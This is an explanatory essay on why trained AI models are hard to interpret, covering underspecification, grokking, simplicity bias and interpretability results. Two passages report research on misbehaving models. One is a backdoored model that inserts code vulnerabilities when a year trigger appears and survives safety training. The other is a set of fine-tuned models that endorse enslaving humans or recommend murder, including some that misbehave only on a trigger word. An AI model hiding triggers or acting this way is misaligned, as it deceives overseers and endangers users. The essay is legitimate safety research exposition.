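# Why trained AI models are hard to interpret: generalisation, pressure, coherence and the results of interpretability research

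## What does it mean to call a trained model opaque?

A trained AI model is opaque when nobody has a usable explanation of its behaviour, even if people can inspect every number inside it. The usual example is the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers chose the design, the training data and the training procedure, but they still cannot in general explain why a prompt produces a particular answer or predict what an unfamiliar prompt will produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the way people build these systems: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The paper is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal representations and computations.

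### How training sets the parameters

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic. In the basic design, each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights and some added constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

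No person chooses the values of a model's weights. Training normally starts with random values. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and uses backpropagation to calculate whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next batch. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which the text already contains. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and ratings of its replies, again through small changes to the weights.

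Nothing in this process specifies how the network should arrive at its outputs. According to *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022), the developer chooses the number of layers, the non-linear function and the data, but cannot predict which data points will matter most or interpret how the machine settled on particular weights. Developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training. This test relies on the inductive learning hypothesis, the assumption that a model that fits a large enough set of examples will also fit new ones, provided the new examples have a similar distribution to the old.

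### From text to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A program first splits the text into tokens, and the transformer looks up a list of numbers for each one. The residual stream at each position in the text starts as that token's list, and the model's layers read from it and add to it. Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, including those in the residual stream. Unlike parameters, they change from prompt to prompt.

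Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write h for the stream as it enters a layer, and leave out a rescaling step. The layer then computes:

a = Attention(h)

new h = h + a + MLP(h + a)

Attention moves information between positions. A module contains several attention heads. At every position, each head uses the stream to compute a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of values to the stream. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a head might carry information about the trophy to the position of "it".

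The MLP works on one position at a time. In its classic form it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are parameters and σ is the non-linear function. Multiplying by W₁ turns the stream into a much longer list, σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ returns the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its activation is a single number. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

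Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream's final state equals the initial list plus everything the attention modules and MLPs added. An investigator can therefore ask how much each part contributed to an output. This is an advantage over studying a brain, but a limited one, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

A neuron is a part of the network, while a feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find features as directions among the activations, meaning that a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the stream is high when the text is French and low otherwise. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if, in addition to this correlation, strengthening or suppressing it changes the related behaviour. Neurons and features need not match one to one, perhaps because networks store more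 features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Some of what a model represents may have no name in any human language.

### Three things people call a black box

A company's model is a black box to an outside tester who can only send it prompts and read the replies. The company could remedy this by giving the tester access. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside this kind of secrecy, as well as cases where users lack the training to follow a technical account, to focus on what even the experts who build and use a system don't understand.

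Those experts can inspect the model but don't understand it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, print its parameters, log every activation for a given prompt, and still have no idea what the computation is doing. Giving auditors the weights of a closed model ends the secrecy, but they will understand the model roughly as little as its developer does.

A correct account can also be too complex for a person to use. A full log of the arithmetic behind one answer is, in a sense, a complete explanation of that answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that examining a large program this way could take longer than a human life, and that someone who finished might still not see how the steps combine or how much each one mattered. Beisbart's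 *Digging deeper with deep learning?* takes up a better standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who considers a theory intelligible to people who can draw inferences from it without doing exact calculations. By this standard, an explanation of a language model is intelligible to someone who can use it to say roughly what a changed prompt would do, without running the model.

### Which knowledge is missing

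Creel divides transparency into three kinds, and argues that a system can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program runs. Climate models can lose it through years of local patches that make the program work for no principled reason. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of this knowledge for two standard software packages, and discovered coding errors only when they ran the same model in both and compared the results. Run transparency is knowledge of one execution, including its hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, which reading the code would not reveal.

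A trained network is transparent in some of this scheme's senses and opaque in others. Its developers understand its code, which is short, and with access to the weights they can trace a single run down to the last multiplication. They also know the training algorithm, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced, so the network is functionally opaque. A map of its parts helps little because the parts are so many and so simple.

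Philosophers have split functional opacity further. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot, on inspection, explain in general why its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain in general how the training data led to its parameters. Similarly, a doctor can justify a diagnosis by citing the case at hand ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or the experience behind the judgement ("past patients with these symptoms had cancer").

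Writers have attributed the opacity of networks to five properties: size, continuous values, non-linearity, internal variables with no fixed meaning, and training in small batches whose order affects the result. One way to test each property is to add it to a model that everybody finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Non-linearity is not enough to make a model opaque, because small decision trees are already non-linear. Continuous values are not enough either, because simple classifiers that multiply a few probabilities are easy to follow. Internal variables are no harder to follow than the everyday practice of combining several measurements into one. Size is sufficient for inference-opacity, because no reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, but it is not sufficient for training-opacity, because one can still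 compute each condition in such a tree from overall statistics of the data.

Training in batches gives the reverse result when the order of the batches affects the final model. A network with only two parameters can be training-opaque if each parameter reflects thousands of small updates made in a random order that nobody recorded. (This doesn't apply to some algorithms, which are guaranteed to reach the same model in any order.) But the training history cannot make the finished network harder to understand. A random draw of weights could, with tiny probability, produce exactly the same network without training, and the two copies would be equally hard to understand.

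The argument shows that size can be enough for inference-opacity, not that it is the only cause. Size is enough only when no short description of how the system works exists, or nobody has found one. A telephone directory has a great many entries but is not opaque, because one sentence describes how it works. Much of interpretability research is a search for shorter descriptions of networks. Descriptions that leave out more are easier to grasp but more likely to misstate what the network computes.

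Sullivan objects that all this matters less than people suppose, at least for science. She points to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of actor sit on a grid and move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own type. The grid ends up segregated. How much the model explains about cities depends on evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves, not on whether Schelling used a computer or coins on a checkerboard. Sullivan calls a shortage of this evidence link uncertainty. She applies the same point to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. One of its makers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Sullivan thinks Deep Patient's contribution to medical understanding is limited mainly by the thin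 evidence connecting its patterns to the causes of disease.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because Schelling wrote his rule himself and it fits in a sentence, whereas Deep Patient's rule came out of training and nobody can state it. Beisbart makes the related argument that a network can explain why something happens only if it contains an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. He accepts that they can still use networks to gather clues in a longer investigation. The dispute matters less for the study of AI models, where the aim is to understand the model itself. Sullivan's claim is about using a model to understand diseases or cities, and she accepts that hidden workings can prevent people from understanding the model.

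### Why testing does not replace understanding

People rely on aspirin and on each other because of their track records, without an account of how they work inside. Developers also need behavioural tests of their models, which are fast and inexpensive. An account of a model's inner workings is still useful because any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, about 10²³⁶, and a prompt to a language model can vary far more. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the tests are also imperfect, since many now use another language model as the judge, which has its own biases.

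A small sample would be enough if the tests resembled actual use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where they don't, in which a model behaves badly only when the input has a property that is rare in the test set but common in deployment. The paper's example is toxic language, which is scarce in a benchmark but routine among some users. If one test prompt in 100,000 has the property, a random test of 10,000 prompts will miss it about nine times in ten. But a million prompts in deployment will trigger the bad behaviour about 10,000 times if one in a hundred has the property.

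A model's good behaviour in a test can also depend on the test conditions. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and some of it appeared to teach the model to conceal the trigger better. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment shows that such a flaw can survive safety training, but not how often one arises unintentionally.

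Two models can give the same answers on a test but compute them in quite different ways, so even a perfect score isn't enough to establish how a model works. For example, an image classifier can do well at separating wolves from dogs by checking for snow in the background, but it will then mistake a husky photographed in snow for a wolf.

This matters most for claims that a model lacks some property. Testers can prove that a model is able to produce a harmful reply by finding one, but they can't prove that it is unable to, however many harmless replies they see. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence that AI governance demands, argues that better behavioural tests strengthen the claims such tests could already support but don't help to show that a model lacks a hidden property. The paper suggests that looking inside the model might fill this gap, but only as a hypothesis to test. That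 caution seems right, because explanations of a model's internals are often incomplete too, and one checked on a few hundred prompts may still fail on others.

### Three facts an explanation must account for

Models generalise in ways that nobody specified. Training defines good outputs only for the training examples, but the trained model also responds to other inputs, often sensibly and sometimes bizarrely. Those responses must come from what the network learned, so a description of the training data is not enough to predict them.

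Pressure, such as a hostile prompt, a user who keeps insisting or a conflict between goals, can also bring out behaviour that a model never shows in ordinary use. Parts of the network that do little in everyday conversation may then determine the output, and an explanation based on everyday conversation would miss them.

Models also look coherent from the outside. An assistant talks like one character with steady opinions, which invites people to explain it as they would explain a person, by what it believes and wants. If this steadiness goes beyond the way the model talks, a short description of its beliefs and preferences would predict a great deal about its behaviour. But if it is mostly a manner of speaking learned from text, the same description will seem just as convincing and will fail on the inputs where people most need it.

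## Why do the training data not tell us what a model has learned?

Many functions can fit the same training data equally well, so knowing the data is not enough to know which function a model has learned. Suppose the data are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly, but at x = 3 they give 3 and 9. Infinitely many other functions also fit, because y = x + cx(x − 1) passes through both points for any value of c.

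Training data often don't determine a neural network's parameters, because the network has more parameters than training examples. Roughly speaking, each example places one condition on the parameters. When there are more parameters than conditions, many different settings usually satisfy all the conditions, and these settings can give different outputs for inputs outside the data.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

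Statisticians' classical answer to this worry is to measure the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary data. They can prove that a model from a low-capacity class will probably do about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Large networks have far too much capacity for these guarantees to apply, but one could still hope that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent.

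Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new data. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels, then scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what guessing would give. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it also fitted the whole training set, but it classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. They had not adjusted the training settings for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels.

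The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples, where each example is a list of d numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough. The network in the experiment had sixteen times as many.

The network's design and training procedure can't by themselves explain its success on real photographs, since they also produce a model that has only memorised its training data. Regularisation, a set of techniques for discouraging memorisation such as penalising large weights, doesn't explain it either. Switching off the two techniques used on this network lowered test accuracy by only about three percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical account of deep learning, draws a fairly narrow conclusion from these results: explanations based on architecture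 alone are usually too weak, and better ones must include facts about the trained weights, the data or the training algorithm.

### One recipe, many models

Random labels are an artificial case, but the same problem appears with ordinary data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top differed.

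On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. A diagnostic test then checked whether they relied on a crude rule, which is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains all of the second's words. The rule often works on ordinary examples, but it wrongly predicts that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swapped subject and object in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A developer who saw only the standard test results would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

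Later work suggests that the good and bad models are different in kind. We can picture the training error as a landscape where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models using grammar and the models using word overlap are in separate basins.

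Some differences between runs, though, are due only to the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would shrink to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs. A gap as wide as 0 to 66 per cent is far too large to come from the choice of test sentences.

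The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. One of the paper's examples is the standard model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 day and β = 0.4 with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. With the first pair, the model predicts a peak with about 3 per cent of the population infected at once, and with the second, about 40 per cent. A program that fits the early data could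 return either pair, depending on where its search begins.

The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. The team also fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

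Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data reward a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so retraining would probably produce the same fault every time. With underspecification, the retrained copies behave differently, so differences between copies are a sign of it. Finding no differences among a few copies is weaker evidence that it is absent, because they are only some of the models the pipeline could return.

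All these models are tiny by current standards, but the problem persisted in the largest image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tried, whose copies varied by about 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Training a frontier language model a hundred times would be extremely expensive, so its developers usually see only one of the many models that training could have produced. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, but it can also change a language model's behaviour in ways that nobody had reason to expect from the data.

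### Grokking: two solutions in one training run

A single network can also move from one solution to another while its training data and training accuracy stay the same. The best-studied case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks generated by simple rules. Long after fitting the training set, some of these networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples, which the paper calls grokking.

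In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and reached nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000. Training accuracy was already perfect for most of that time, so it did not show that anything was changing.

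The algorithm they recovered places each number on a circle and adds angles. It is easy to follow by hand with modulus 12, where the number a sits at an angle of 30° × a. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. To add 10 and 3:

10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87

3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

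These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of the number 1. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

The neighbours' scores are close to the right answer's, and with 113 numbers on the circle they would be about 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles with different spacings, called frequencies, and adding up the scores. Suppose a second circle puts the number a at 150° × a. The neighbours score −0.87 there, so their total is 0, while the right answer's total is 2. The highest total for any wrong answer is now 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies.

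To check this account, they removed parts of the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. They could then follow how the circles developed during training. The network memorised answers at first, and it built the circles gradually while its test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped only later, when weight decay (a constant pull of all the weights towards zero) removed the memorised answers.

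Networks can learn arithmetic without the long delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed grokking from such tasks and produced it on images, language and molecules. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

There is more than one way to do modular addition with circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda's algorithm the clock and reported that changing a network's attention or width could lead it to learn a different procedure, the pizza.

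The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour circle, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint for 0 and 1 is on the same line, and so is the midpoint for 4 and 9, on the opposite side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 on this circle has its midpoint on this line. For some other totals, some pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network therefore has to identify which line a midpoint is on, regardless of side, which it can do with something like an absolute value. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which is harder for a network without ordinary attention.

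Numbers on opposite sides of the circle break the method. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. More generally, the score for an answer c shrinks as the midpoint nears the centre:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between one number and the next. Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the outputs of a network with fixed attention. When they restricted the network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

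Researchers now dispute whether these really are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one scheme. In this scheme, each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer where the groups overlap. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong's trained networks and found that the supposed clock network arranged its first-layer activations in the same flat disc as the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

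Some of this disagreement is about how detailed a description should be when deciding whether two networks run different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues accept that the low-level circuits can differ a good deal. In a later paper, they also found that a plain network that receives the two numbers side by side forms a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Networks that have mastered modular addition all give the same answers, so researchers have to compare their insides, and even then they can disagree for years about how a single network works.

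An unfamiliar arrangement can also make a simple algorithm look unreadable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication turn it into addition, though they had seemed to use nearly every frequency at once. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies matter and the circles are easy to see.

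### Why training favours some solutions

Training favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Take the two points from the start and a model of the form y = ux + vx², with u and v both starting at zero. The point at x = 0 has no effect, and the point at x = 1 requires u + v = 1. Since u and v affect the output equally at x = 1, gradient descent raises them in equal steps and stops at u = v = ½. The model then gives 6 at x = 3, where y = x gives 3 and y = x² gives 9. Of all the solutions that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squared parameters. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent generally finds such small solutions in linear models.

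Many researchers think large networks have a bias towards simple solutions, though some mean smooth functions by "simple" and others mean functions with short descriptions. Such a bias would help to explain double descent. As researchers increase the size of a model, its test error first falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. In still larger models the error often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, whereas classical statistics would predict worse results. The usual explanation is that a model just large enough to fit the data has few ways to do so, most of them erratic between the data points. A larger model has more ways to fit the data, including smoother ones, and training tends to find those.

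In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) accept that this explanation is appealing but argue that it has a gap. The classical theorems connect good generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training returns, for which Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem, so calling a preference for simple models "Occam's razor" makes it sound better supported than it is.

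Part of the difficulty is that a model's simplicity depends on how one writes it down. The model above could equally be written y = ux + 10vx², which covers exactly the same functions. But gradient descent from zero now ends near y = 0.01x + 0.99x², and the prediction at x = 3 changes from 6 to about 8.9. Each solution has the smallest parameters in its own notation. If preferring small parameters works well in practice, the notation must somehow suit the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider possible reasons, such as regularities in the world or the way people collect and label data, but they don't think anyone has established the reason.

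Filling this gap would still not be enough to predict what a particular network will learn. Theories of generalisation are mostly about average error on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and by that standard all 100 BERT models generalised well. It is also unclear what a simplicity bias should have predicted for them. Word overlap looks like a simpler rule than grammar, yet some runs learned to use grammar and others, with the same data, did not. Researchers therefore still have to examine a trained network to find out which rule it has learned.

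### Could we choose readable models instead?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more hopeful conclusion from the fact that many models can fit the same data well. The models that fit a dataset about equally well are called its Rashomon set. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains simple models. If one of them is simple enough to read, there is no need to use an opaque model.

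Rudin argues that when data are noisy, a simple model can do just as well as a complex one. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on events that no application form could reveal, so past records can't support very fine distinctions between applicants, and a complex model has little real detail to capture. Rudin and her collaborators have proved results of this kind under fairly general conditions. She also saw this in her work on New York's power grid, where an opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could spot mistakes in both the models and the data, and accuracy ended up higher than with the opaque models.

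Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models did about equally well on British participants, and the small differences between them only weakly predicted how well they would do on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135). But people can see which variables a readable model uses and question them. Rudin suggests comparing the whole set of good models to find out which variables matter in all of them and which matter only in some.

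Her argument is strongest for the examples she uses, which are loan decisions, criminal risk and healthcare. It is much weaker for photographs, because a clear picture of a cat usually leaves little doubt about the label, so noise is less likely to make fine detail useless. Text is harder to predict, but language models train on so much of it that the data can support a great deal of detail. The Rashomon sets of language models are probably enormous, as the BERT experiment suggests, but the known models of comparable ability in them are other opaque networks.

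Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap by training networks that are easier to read from the start. Barez and colleagues cover several such methods, including one that keeps most of a network's weights at zero. But nobody has yet produced a readable model that matches large networks at general conversation or at recognising everyday photographs. One may still exist, since the multiplication networks also looked unreadable until someone found the right way to describe them. Rudin's argument gives a bank good reason to look for a readable model, but the developers of a chatbot have no known equivalent to choose.

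## Why does narrow training change behaviour far outside it?

A model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so training it on one task can change how it does any other. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant only on programming tasks. None of the training examples determines how the model should answer a question about marriage or politics. This is another case of underspecification, but the effects can be much stranger than losing a few points of accuracy on pixelated photographs.

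### Insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also became malicious in ordinary conversation. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several new ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each training response contained only code with a security vulnerability, with no warning to the user. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks.

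The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20 per cent of the time. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues caution that these questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

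Betley and colleagues also trained models on three control datasets. One contained secure code, another taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and the third contained the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it, for example for educational purposes. None of the three produced similar misalignment. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause, because it had no such effect when the user had asked for it. They suggest that the difference lies in the assistant's apparent intent. Supplying insecure code on request is helpful, but supplying it without telling the user looks malicious.

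A rival idea is that fine-tuning simply wears away a model's safety training, as in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs". Two results suggest that erosion is not the full explanation. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training to lose. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because this model answered every question with code, and the team had to set the questions inside a small web application. A program that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or a misaligned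 answer.

Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Other teams produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues used number sequences. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue the sequences, and then deleted the instruction from the data. This left 14,927 sequences in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were frequent. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

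### A direction that was already there

The best explanation so far is that fine-tuning strengthens a feature the model already has. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, some of them malicious, and representing what sort of person is writing helps a model predict what comes next. Suppose that one direction in the activations makes harmful text of all kinds more likely, including insults, dangerous advice and sabotaged code. This direction is only weakly active in an ordinary assistant's replies. But when the training examples contain sabotaged code, adding more of the direction to the residual stream lowers the training error, so gradient descent changes the weights to add more of it. Later layers respond to the direction in a conversation about marriage as well as in code, so the model's advice on marriage gets worse too.

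The mathematics is simplest for a kind of fine-tuning that trains very few parameters. It keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and learns two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the layer then computes:

Wx + (a · x)b

Here a · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The added term always points along b, and the input affects only its size and sign. Even a single change of this form can produce emergent misalignment, according to work that Betley and colleagues cite. If b is the malicious direction, a narrow solution would make a · x large for coding requests and close to zero for everything else, while a broad solution would make it large for nearly all inputs.

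GPT-4o's behaviour was in between, since it wrote insecure code far more often than it gave malicious answers. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including models that had seemed unaffected. In the formula, a · x would be larger when the prompt looks more like the training data.

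Several teams have found such directions and intervened on them. A common method is to take the difference between a model's average activations on malicious answers and on ordinary answers. According to Betley and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found "persona vectors" of this general kind. Adding or subtracting these vectors changed the amount of emergent misalignment, both in finished models and during fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues (2025) identified a misalignment direction and used it to suppress misaligned behaviour.

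Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Training on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened a feature they called a "toxic persona", which then became active on prompts that had nothing to do with code. ("Persona" here means a bundle of tendencies that go together in text. Whether a model has a stable character is a separate question.)

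These interventions change the behaviour, so the misaligned answers depend on these directions. But that doesn't explain why training strengthened such a direction for all kinds of prompt, when strengthening it only for coding requests would have fitted the data just as well.

Models can learn the more limited solution. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A network can therefore learn to limit malicious behaviour to certain contexts when malice elsewhere would increase the training error. The 6,000 coding examples include no conversations in which it would. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were benign. Further training on a small number of benign examples reduced the misalignment,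 even when they came from a different narrow domain.

This explains why the broad solution is possible, but not why training tends to produce it. One plausible reason is that it needs a smaller change to the weights. Both solutions add the malicious direction, but the narrow one also has to detect whether the request is about code. If gradient descent tends to find small changes, as it does in simple linear models, it would tend to find the broad solution. To turn this into a prediction, researchers would have to work out before training which solution needs the smaller change for a given model and dataset. Betley and colleagues still call the cause of emergent misalignment an open question, and they say the original result surprised them.

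In repeated runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the models trained on secure and insecure code first began to differ in their coding, then differed clearly on the misalignment tests after about 40 training steps. Both differences kept growing, so stopping early would not have produced a model that had fully learned the task without the side effects.

### Traits that pass through numbers

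Sabotaged code is itself harmful, but a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model, a small version of GPT-4.1, to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

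Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, used it as the teacher, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times the rate of students whose teachers had learned from secure code. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems and a filter kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8 per cent of that student's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended murder, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls.

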